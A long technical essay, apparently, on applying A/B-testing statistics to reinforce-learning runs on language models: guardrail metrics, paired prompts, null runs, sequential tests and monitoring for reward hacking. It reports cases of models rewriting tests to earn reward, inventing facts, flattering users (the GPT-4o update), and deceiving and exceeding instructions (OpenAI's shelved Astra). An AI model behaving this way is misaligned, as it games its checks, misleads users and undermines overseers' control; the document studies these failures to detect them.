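Take a coding agent that solves 80% of held-out tasks. Its developer will accept a loss of less than 2 points and gives each checkpoint a separate random set of prompts, with one rollout per prompt. With 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) = 1.79 percentage points.

To pass at the one-sided 5% level, the new checkpoint must score at least −2 + 1.645 × 1.79 = 0.94 points higher than the old one. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the new one will pass only 30% of the time.

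The number of prompts needed per checkpoint is

n = (1.645 + z)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²,

where p is the success rate and z depends on the power. For 80% power z is 0.842, so

n = 2.487² × 0.32 / 0.02² ≈ 4,950.

Halving the margin would quadruple this number. The calculation also assumes that the checkpoints are equally good. If the new checkpoint is truly 1 point worse, which is within the margin, the developer would need about 20,000 prompts for the same chance of showing that the loss is below 2 points.

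With ten such guardrails and no success metric, each needs 98% power for an overall power of at least 80%, so z is 2.054 and n is about 10,950. Adding one success metric raises n to about 11,200. If each guardrail covers a different ability and needs its own tasks, ten guardrails and two checkpoints require 219,000 rollouts, about as many as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 uses in nine training steps. Metrics such as success, hack rate and token use can share rollouts, which reduces the total considerably.

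Spotify's experimenters sometimes hesitate to add a guardrail metric because of the sample size it requires. If they leave the metric out but still consider it when they decide, the risk of error remains without being controlled.

### Pairing the same prompts

Running both checkpoints on the same prompts can save a lot of data. Some prompts are easy and others hard, and this variation cancels when the developer compares results on the same prompt. Suppose both checkpoints solve three quarters of the prompts 95% of the time and the rest 35% of the time, for an average of 80%. With one rollout each, their results differ on

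0.75 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 18.5%

of the prompts. This 0.185 replaces the 0.32 in the formula, and n falls from 4,950 to about 2,860. The saving in distinct prompts is larger, because the two checkpoints now share one set of 2,860 instead of using 9,900 between them. Pairing saves nothing if every prompt is equally hard.

The same differences in difficulty make repeated rollouts less informative when the checkpoints use separate prompts. Rollouts from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation measures this tendency as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts:

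ρ = variance of pass rates across prompts / [p(1 − p)] = 0.0675 / 0.16 = 0.42.

With k rollouts per prompt, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance for the same number of independent rollouts. For 16 rollouts the factor is 7.3, so 1,600 rollouts from 100 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as 218 independent ones. A developer who treated all 1,600 as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.7. A checkpoint that had truly worsened by the full 2 points would then pass the guardrail 27% of the time instead of 5%.

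The correct calculation for paired prompts is simple. The developer averages the rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the old checkpoint's average from the new one's, and computes the standard error from these differences:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of prompts).

Extra rollouts per prompt average out the luck of individual attempts, but not real differences in how training affected each prompt. Suppose half of the hard prompts rise from 35% to 65% and half fall to 5%, while half of the easy ones rise by 5 points and half fall by 5, leaving the average unchanged. With one rollout per prompt, the developer needs 2,860 prompts, and therefore 2,860 rollouts per checkpoint. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the developer needs only about 530 prompts but about 8,500 rollouts per checkpoint, which is worthwhile when tasks are scarce and computing is cheap.

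Prompts can be related too. If 50 bugs come from the same software project, an agent that learns the project's conventions may improve on all of them at once. The developer should then average over the project's prompts first and treat the project as the unit of analysis.

### Which worsening to tolerate

No formula can set the margin, and even Spotify's experimenters often struggle to choose it. The choice is harder in RL because training is meant to change behaviour. An agent that learns to test its repairs will use more tokens, and one that learns to admit failure will report fewer completed tasks. A guardrail set to fail on every such change would block the improvement the developer wanted.

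A margin only makes sense for a metric with a clear bad direction. Response length, entropy and distance from the starting model have none, so for these the developer can set a normal range and read rollouts when a value leaves it. For tokens per solved task, the margin should reflect how many extra tokens the expected gain justifies. The developer should set the margin before seeing the results, when there is less temptation to widen it for a promising checkpoint.

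The right margin also depends on the metric's starting value. A 2-point drop in an 80% success rate loses one success in 40, but a 2-point rise in a 1% hack rate triples it. Because RL amplifies successful hacks, an absolute cap on the hack rate is safer than an allowance for each new checkpoint. Repeated allowances add up for other metrics too. Five consecutive releases could each lose 1.9 points, staying within a 2-point margin, and together lose 9.5 points. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference model as well as its predecessor would reveal this drift.

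Sometimes an improving metric needs a limit. Greater skill at finding software flaws counts as an improvement on most scorecards, but past some point it requires stronger safeguards before development continues. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework for severe risks.

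### Investigating, pausing and blocking a release

A team needs separate limits for triggering different responses, because a false alarm that leads someone to read 50 rollouts does far less harm than one that stops a large run. The burden of proof also differs between responses. The scheme below is an inference from the A/B testing rules.

| Response | Evidence | Example for the hack rate |
|---|---|---|
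| Investigate | The estimate crosses a low limit | Estimate above 1% |
| Pause the run | Strong evidence of a serious problem | 95% confident that the rate is above 3% |
| Block the release | No proof that the metric is acceptable | Not 95% confident that the rate is below 2% |

Suppose readers estimate a hack rate of 2.5% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which gives one-sided 95% bounds of 1.5% and 3.5%. The team should investigate and may let the run continue, but it can't release the checkpoint. Collecting more data might clear the checkpoint or justify a pause. If the team checks these limits at every checkpoint, it also needs to allow for repeated testing, which the next section covers.

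Statistical limits suit common and moderately harmful behaviour. For a severe event, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, a single confirmed case should be enough to pause the run, because waiting for a statistically significant increase would mean letting more cases happen.

### How OpenAI has acted on its limits

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at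 working without human help.

The decision follows the logic of a guardrail, since a large expected gain did not make up for failing the alignment tests. The gain and the failure may have been connected, because an agent that rarely stops to ask can finish more work unaided but also has more chances to exceed its instructions. "Didn't quite meet the bar" implies a standard, but it is unclear whether that was a numerical limit or an overall judgement of the results.

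OpenAI also stopped training Astra for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it built new safeguards, according to Alex Heath, quoted by the blog thezvi. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company had paused internal access to a model after failures that its evaluations had missed, then restored access after new tests.

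On the day it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Developers would have to show that continuing was acceptable, much as a non-inferiority test requires, instead of continuing by default until something went wrong.

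OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training in the research stage takes place without internet access, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop sets a limit of zero on internet access, which is practical because internet access is much easier to define and detect than deception.

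A limit on deception depends on how well the evaluations measure it, because a model could deceive and still stay within every margin if the tests fail to detect it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, agreed in November to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining its evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will check whether the evaluations capture behaviours including deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

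## Telling a real change from noise: null runs, reruns and repeated looks

A metric can cross a limit by luck or because the measuring software is faulty, and a team that checks more often will see more of these false alarms. Web companies run tests in which nothing has changed, to see whether their systems still show a difference, and they rerun tests whose results look too good. RL teams can do both, but the statistical methods for repeated looks are harder for them to apply, because those methods usually assume that the product under test stays the same, and a model changes during training.

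### Tests in which nothing has changed

An A/A test splits users into two groups and gives both the same product. At a 95% confidence level, about 5% of these tests should show a significant difference. A much higher share means the standard errors are too small or something makes the groups differ. Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding problems in real systems and recommend running it continuously.

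A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, also show people what noise looks like. In one Microsoft test, the measured effect started below zero and climbed for four days, and a straight line through the points would have crossed zero on the fifth. In a real experiment, someone hoping for success would have concluded that users were warming to the feature. Each point was an average of all the data so far, and such averages are noisy at first and then settle. When a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after 21 days.

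A smoothed reward curve can mislead in the same way. If each point averages 20 training steps, neighbouring points share 19 of their 20 values, so pure noise will seem to drift.

A developer can run an A/A test on an evaluation by giving one checkpoint two random sets of prompts and comparing the scores. Suppose the software treats 16 rollouts from each of 100 prompts as independent, which made the standard error 2.7 times too small in an earlier example. About 47% of these comparisons would then look significant instead of 5%. The developer would soon notice the error, because 40 comparisons would produce about 19 false alarms instead of two.

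### Surprising results and reruns

Twyman's law is that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Microsoft applied it to a test of the drop-down menu that filters Bing's results by date. Few people use this menu, and the team ran the test only to catch bugs, yet user satisfaction rose significantly. Microsoft found no obvious fault, so it reran the test with newly randomised users and more traffic. In the rerun, almost all the engagement metrics were flat.

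Bing reruns every test in which a key metric improves. Dmitriev and colleagues describe one case in which a measure of user satisfaction that very few changes improve had risen with a p-value of 0.029. The rerun, with twice the traffic, showed no significant change.

Significant gains should often disappear on a rerun if few changes really improve the metric. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes really improve it and the test detects 80% of them, or 16. About 25 of the other 980 (2.5%) will show a significant gain by chance, so most of the 41 apparent gains are false. A rerun with double the traffic would confirm nearly all of the 16 real gains but, on average, fewer than one of the 25 false ones.

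False positives also tend to be borderline. When a change has no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so four fifths of those below 0.05 lie between 0.01 and 0.05. If reruns keep giving borderline results, Dmitriev and colleagues suggest combining them with Fisher's method. For two tests whose p-values have the product q,

combined p-value = q(1 − ln q).

Fisher's method combines two p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, whose product is 0.0042, into a single p-value of 0.027. The calculation must include every rerun, not just the promising ones.

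A rerun also needs fresh users. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment with surprising effects, many of which vanished in a larger rerun. Bing had reused the same groups of users across experiments, so the effects of an earlier experiment could carry over into a later one. Three months after one bad bug, the affected groups had not fully recovered. An RL run restarted from an old checkpoint has a similar weakness because it inherits everything the model had learned by that point, including any reward hack.

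### Null runs with a random reward

RL has several counterparts to the A/A test, and each isolates a different source of change:

| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The same checkpoint, tested twice | Noise in the evaluation |
| The same recipe with a new random seed | Luck in the training |
| The same recipe with a random reward | Gains that do not depend on rewarding the right answers |
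| The same recipe with a loophole removed | The effect of the loophole |

A random seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the words the model samples.

A model's benchmark score can rise even when its rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. If the two effects simply add, only 7.7 of those 29.1 points came from tying the reward to correctness. The paper also reports gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the format and 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

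The result depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. They argue that clipping favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce. Qwen often wrote out code while reasoning, without running it, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

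Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence that Qwen had been trained on MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on a newer benchmark. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

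Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report such gains on Llama and QwQ models too, and calculate that clipping is too weak to teach a model directly. They propose that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective data. They trained each checkpoint 16 times, giving both the same rollouts and the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. Both were rewarded for the same mistakes, so the difference must come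 from the model being trained.

The prompt also matters. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%.

The cause is still unsettled, but a developer can use the null run without knowing it. If random rewards raise a benchmark score almost as much as real ones, a gain on that benchmark is poor evidence that the real reward works. Gupta and Joshi recommend running baselines with random and format-only rewards, and using tests newer than the model.

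An even simpler baseline is a better prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain came from adapting to a chat template that had lowered its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in RL papers with official ones, and argue that RL should at least beat adding worked examples to the prompt without any training.

### Runs with the loophole removed

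Comparing two runs that differ only in one loophole shows the loophole's effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound scorer. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the scorer also rewarded the word "python", and stuck at 64.3% when it rewarded answers opening with "Certainly". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

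Some loopholes matter less. In another experiment from the survey, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20.

The clean run also measures the monitor's false alarms. When the agent can't reach the test files, every flag for rewriting them is a false alarm. Planted loopholes complement this by measuring how many hacks the monitor catches. Because the clean run lasts as long as the real one, it also shows whether false alarms increase as the model starts writing longer answers or using more tools.

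### How much results vary between seeds

Both testing and training a model introduce noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the noise from testing. They tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate the answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The noise was greatest on small tests such as AIME 2024, whose 30 problems are worth 3.3 points each. Changing the hardware shifted one model's score by up to 8 points.

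On AIME 2024, the gains that several RL methods had reported over a small DeepSeek model were no larger than the variation in that model's own score between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least ten runs. This removes most of the randomness that comes from sampling answers, but the test's 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

Random variation between training runs is harder to measure because each sample is a whole run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation of final scores was about 0.5 points or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter ones. But three runs give only a rough estimate. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.26 to 3.1 points.

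Other runs vary far more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences between three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. The variation depended on the metric. All three runs still reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length.

Reward hacking can make some runs fail and others succeed even when they differ only in their random seed. Gupta and Joshi describe ten such runs, trained against a model that judged answers as right or wrong. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. If half of all runs collapse, a team that tries three still has a 12.5% chance of seeing no collapse.

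Testing each model on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of at least 1.41 points. A gap of less than 2.8 points between two recipes could then easily be luck, even if the developer measured both final models perfectly.

### When a team can afford only one large run

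A team that can't repeat its largest run can still compare two of its checkpoints on fresh prompts to decide which to release. The comparison is valid even if the better checkpoint owes its advantage to luck in training, because the team would release that same checkpoint. Luck does matter for the claim that a new recipe produces better models, because another run of the same recipe might turn out worse.

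For claims about the recipe, smaller models can give a rough idea of the variation. The smaller models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied more than the larger ones. If that held generally, estimates from small models would tend to be too high, but one comparison can't establish that it does. Small models may also fail to find a hack that the large one discovers.

The team could also restart the large run from a checkpoint saved before the metric moved, using two or three new seeds, and train each branch for a short time. If the hack rate jumps in every branch, the original jump probably wasn't a fluke of one sequence of rollouts. The checkpoint has to be that early because if the model had already learned the hack, every branch would start with it.

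### Repeated looks

A significance level of 5% applies to one look at the data. In one of Dmitriev and colleagues' examples, a Bing team planned a two-week test and saw a significant gain after one week. It could not validly stop there, because checking early had added an extra chance of a false positive. Extending a disappointing test causes the same problem. An Xbox team that found no effect after two weeks wanted to continue, but testing again after four weeks would have raised the false positive rate to about 8%.

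For a change with no effect, the chance of at least one significant result grows with the number of equally spaced looks:

| Looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Looking at one metric five times during a run produces fewer false positives than looking at five independent metrics once each, because each look reuses the earlier data. A team that knows it will look five times can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each look. RL teams often don't know how many times they will look, because they extend runs that are going well and stop others early.

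### An always-valid test

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that allows any number of looks. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and the odds are fair if the claim is true. The key property, given in a freeCodeCamp tutorial on such tests, is that the expected next value is at most the current one, given everything seen so far. If nothing has changed, the bettor therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 at any point is evidence of a change at the 5% level.

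To compare two saved checkpoints, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a typical size τ for the differences worth finding, such as 3 percentage points.
2. Run both checkpoints on fresh prompts, and record the new result minus the old one for each prompt.
3. After n prompts, compute the average difference d and, with σ² as the variance of the differences,

   Λ = √(σ² / (σ² + nτ²)) × exp(n²τ²d² / (2σ²(σ² + nτ²))).

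4. Stop if Λ reaches 20. Otherwise collect more prompts or give up.

The formula averages the winnings from many bets, each on a different true effect, with τ controlling how large those effects tend to be. Take σ² = 0.185, as when two checkpoints of equal overall ability get different results on 18.5% of prompts:

| Prompts so far | Average difference | Ordinary p-value | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 points | 0.009 | 5.9 |
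| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 0.027 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 0.002 | 25.1 |

An ordinary test would have shown a significant gain after 500 prompts, when the gain looked larger than it did later. The always-valid test doesn't reach significance until some point between 1,000 and 2,000 prompts. It needs more data because its threshold is stricter. At 1,000 prompts, the difference must be 3.06 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single planned test.

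The same method gives an interval that stays valid at every look. After 2,000 prompts, the interval is the average difference plus or minus 2.9 points. If the new checkpoint were 1 point ahead, the lower end would be −1.9, so the checkpoint would pass a guardrail with a 2-point margin.

### Stopping for harm and declaring success

Companies have to check test results early and often because a bad change can hurt users within minutes. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe how Netflix uses sequential tests to compare new software with the current version during deployment. These tests compare the whole distribution of a measurement, so they can detect a change that makes a few users wait much longer even if the average hardly moves.

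Airbnb uses a separate rule for emergencies, which Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*. During an experiment's first 24 hours, a system gradually shows the change to more users and shuts the experiment down if a metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. Airbnb leaves smaller drops to the full analysis. More than 85% of experiment starts use the system, which has helped prevent dozens of incidents.

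Stopping only for harm does not make false successes more likely. If a team tests for success once, at the planned end, a useless change has a 5% chance of passing without early stopping. Stopping some tests early for harm can only reduce that chance. It may also stop some harmless changes, but the team can restart those.

Success also takes longer to establish, because a change that helps on its first day may not help later. An RL team could therefore check for hacking at every checkpoint, using a rule that accounts for repeated looks, but judge improvement only at a step chosen in advance and on prompts it has not used before.

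### When the model keeps changing

The two-checkpoint test works because neither model changes while the developer collects data. During training, the model changes from the first update, so the null hypothesis of no change is false. Any test will reject it with enough rollouts, whether the model has learned to do mathematics or to cheat. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, and testing them on the same prompts makes their errors similar, so three rises in a row are not independent evidence.

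A fixed limit gives a more useful claim to test, because it can remain true throughout a healthy run. Suppose readers check random rollouts, each from a different prompt, for evidence against the claim that the hack rate is at most 1%. Start a score at 1, multiply it by 3 for every confirmed hack and by 0.98 for every honest rollout, and raise an alarm at 20. The exact second factor is 0.97/0.99, which makes the bet fair when the rate is 1%:

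0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1.

Three hacks in 300 rollouts give a score of 0.06, and nine give a score of 52. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the model changes between readings or in response to them. This guarantee requires only that the true rate stays within the limit at every step and that the rollouts are a fair sample of the current model's output.

This test is slow to detect a change late in a run because its score still includes the evidence from earlier rollouts. After 2,000 rollouts without hacks, the score is so close to zero that detecting a rise in the hack rate to 3% would take about 3,300 more rollouts, compared with about 230 at the start.

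Change-point detection means looking for the moment when a process shifts. A common method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), uses the same score but resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long healthy period can't delay the alarm. The reset also weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the alarm threshold is 10,000, false alarms will be at least 10,000 rollouts apart on average, but a long enough run will eventually produce one. At that threshold, a rise to 3% would take about 700 rollouts to detect, and a jump to 50% about 17.

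The table compares the options. Its conclusions are inferences from the statistics, not results from RL experiments.

| Method | Guarantee during an RL run |
|---|---|
| Compare two saved checkpoints on fresh prompts | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm per planned comparison |
| Always-valid test of a fixed limit | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole run |
| CUSUM with a fixed limit | A minimum average gap between false alarms |
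| Change-point detection on the reward or response length | None, unless the team knows how a healthy run should trend |

The last method can still help a developer decide which rollouts to read, but comparing a checkpoint with a fixed reference is a more reliable way to decide whether to keep it. A team could run CUSUM continuously on the hack rate and make the more demanding comparison with the reference after an alarm or at planned intervals.

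### Effects that fade and effects that arrive late

Microsoft's Edge browser shows frequently visited sites on its new-tab page. In a four-week test, people who had never added a site saw a one-time message suggesting they add one. Clicks on these sites rose by 2.07% and clicks on the whole page by 0.96%. When Dmitriev and colleagues looked at each day separately, they saw the gain shrink quickly. Almost all of it came from the visit in which the message appeared, and later visits showed no significant effect. Without this check, the team might have built more such messages.

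A novelty effect is a benefit that fades as people get used to a change, and a primacy effect is one that grows. Kohavi and colleagues warn that most suspected cases of either are just noise in the first days of a test. They could not find any experiment in which such an effect turned a significant loss into a significant gain, or the reverse.

Early results are less reliable in RL fine-tuning than in A/B tests. A model may gain points quickly by learning the expected answer format, but that gain stops once it gets the format right every time. Reward hacking can start much later and then dominate the run, so a healthy first hundred steps are weak evidence about the next hundred.

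In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their data cover about 19.3 million rollouts from 325 runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version that accepted bad code. In the other runs, the model could memorise the example answers.

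SimHack simulates a run without training a language model:

1. Before any RL, the developer samples answers to each prompt to estimate how often the model solves it, hacks it or does neither.
2. At each simulated step, SimHack draws outcomes from these probabilities for the prompts in the batch.
3. It raises or lowers the probabilities according to which outcomes earned more reward than others from the same prompt. A hack on one prompt can also make hacks on other prompts more likely.
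4. It repeats the simulation many times and reports a range of onset times.

It learns the size of these effects from a few real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the small model, then predicted eight recipes for the larger one, with different learning rates, prompt orders and numbers of rollouts. They compared the predictions with real runs, and did the same for an estimate based on five real runs of each recipe:

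| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting the earliest fifth of onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The timing of onset varies so much between seeds that using five real runs to predict the median onset of other runs gave an error of 23.5%. SimHack's advantage almost disappears for the earliest onsets, which matter most to a developer deciding when to start watching closely. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking seldom became dominant before those runs ended. SimHack's average error on the other seven recipes was 12.9%.

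Hacking did not always start earlier when the initial hack rate was higher. It did tend to start earlier with more rollouts per prompt, probably because they make a rare hack easier to find. It also started earlier when training began with easy prompts than with many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard prompts left for later produce few honest solutions to compete with the hacks.

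They then used SimHack to choose four prompt orders that should delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model took.

These are good results for screening recipes, but the conditions were narrow, since the new runs used prompts from the same pool as the reference runs and detectors could recognise the hacks. SimHack can't predict the onset of a hack that nobody has named, and nobody has yet shown that runs of a small model can predict a frontier agent's behaviour.

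### The bias from picking the best checkpoint

Developers often test many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score, which is probably too high partly because of luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best one will look 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points better than it is, on average. With 60 checkpoints, the average difference is about 3.5 points.

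Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces this bias, because a lucky set of prompts raises all the scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the exaggeration with ten checkpoints falls to

1.54 × 1.5 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 1.0 point.

The chosen checkpoint may still do better on those prompts than on others. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many RL-trained models did significantly worse on the newer AIME 2025 problems, which resembles overfitting to the older test.

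The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of prompts and measure it on a second set not used in the choice. If the second result is disappointing and the team picks another checkpoint because of it, the team needs a third set to measure the new one. Choosing by training reward is worse, because it favours checkpoints that exploit flaws in the reward as well as those that scored well by chance.

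Selecting the best run can mislead even when its score is accurate. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, 16 runs trained the later checkpoint with random rewards on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts. One reached 80.0%, but the average was 18.0%. A developer with the 80% model could reasonably use it, but would be wrong to expect another run of the same recipe to match it. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the final checkpoint beside the best one, along with the variation between seeds.

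## When the model is trained on the metric that checks it

Picking the best of 60 checkpoints already inflates the score used to pick it. Including a score in the reward puts it under much stronger optimization pressure, because the algorithm adjusts the model to improve it at every step. A/B testing has no equivalent, because a web page doesn't change in response to its metrics during a test. Page load time therefore means the same thing on the last day as on the first.

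A web team whose success depends on clicks will propose features that attract clicks, and over a few years it may tune the product closely to that metric. But it tries perhaps a few dozen changes a year, and somebody has to think of each one. By contrast, one of the small RL runs described below scored 102,400 responses, and the algorithm reinforced whatever scored well, whether or not anyone had anticipated it.

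### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

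As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.2 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15 higher overall. If the thumbs signal gets more than 60% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher.

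Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automatic tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results, and it launched the model.

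The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### The missing guardrail and the shared signal

OpenAI's account documents one clear fault, the lack of a guardrail for sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process tracked it, although the company had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI did test for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

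The same account suggests a second fault, which is that thumbs ratings helped train the model and then judge it. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid answers and 75% of flattering ones, and training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%. The thumbs-up rate then rises from 61.5% to 66%. With 10,000 ratings for each version, that gain is 6.6 standard errors. The A/B test would correctly show that the update caused more thumbs-ups, but this would be weak evidence of a better model, because training had aimed at thumbs-ups.

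OpenAI does not say which measures in the A/B test improved, so the shared signal may have mattered less than this example suggests. But the other measures may not have helped much, since they came from the same people reacting to the same answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer.

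The lack of a sycophancy guardrail is the better-supported explanation of why OpenAI missed the problem. A good sycophancy test would have caught it even with thumbs ratings in both training and the A/B test, whereas dropping the ratings from the A/B test would only have removed some false reassurance. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that having so many makes it easy to discount whatever they don't measure. The testers' impressions deserved extra weight because they didn't depend on the ratings used to train the model.

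A new sycophancy test would also be an obvious addition to the reward, where it would have the same weakness as the thumbs ratings.

### Training against real and simulated monitors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what happens when a monitor's verdict affects the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with a flaw in each:

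| Environment | What earned reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that compiles (0.5) and passes the tests (3.0) | Replacing the test |
| Medical questions | Agreeing with a physician's answer (1.0) or, failing that, with the patient's suggestion (0.5) | Agreeing with a patient who is wrong |
| Short biographies | Detail (counted double), correctness and quality | Inventing facts |

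Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds. Wong and colleagues counted a programming run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the answers became almost useless. Without a monitor, all ten programming runs were hacked.

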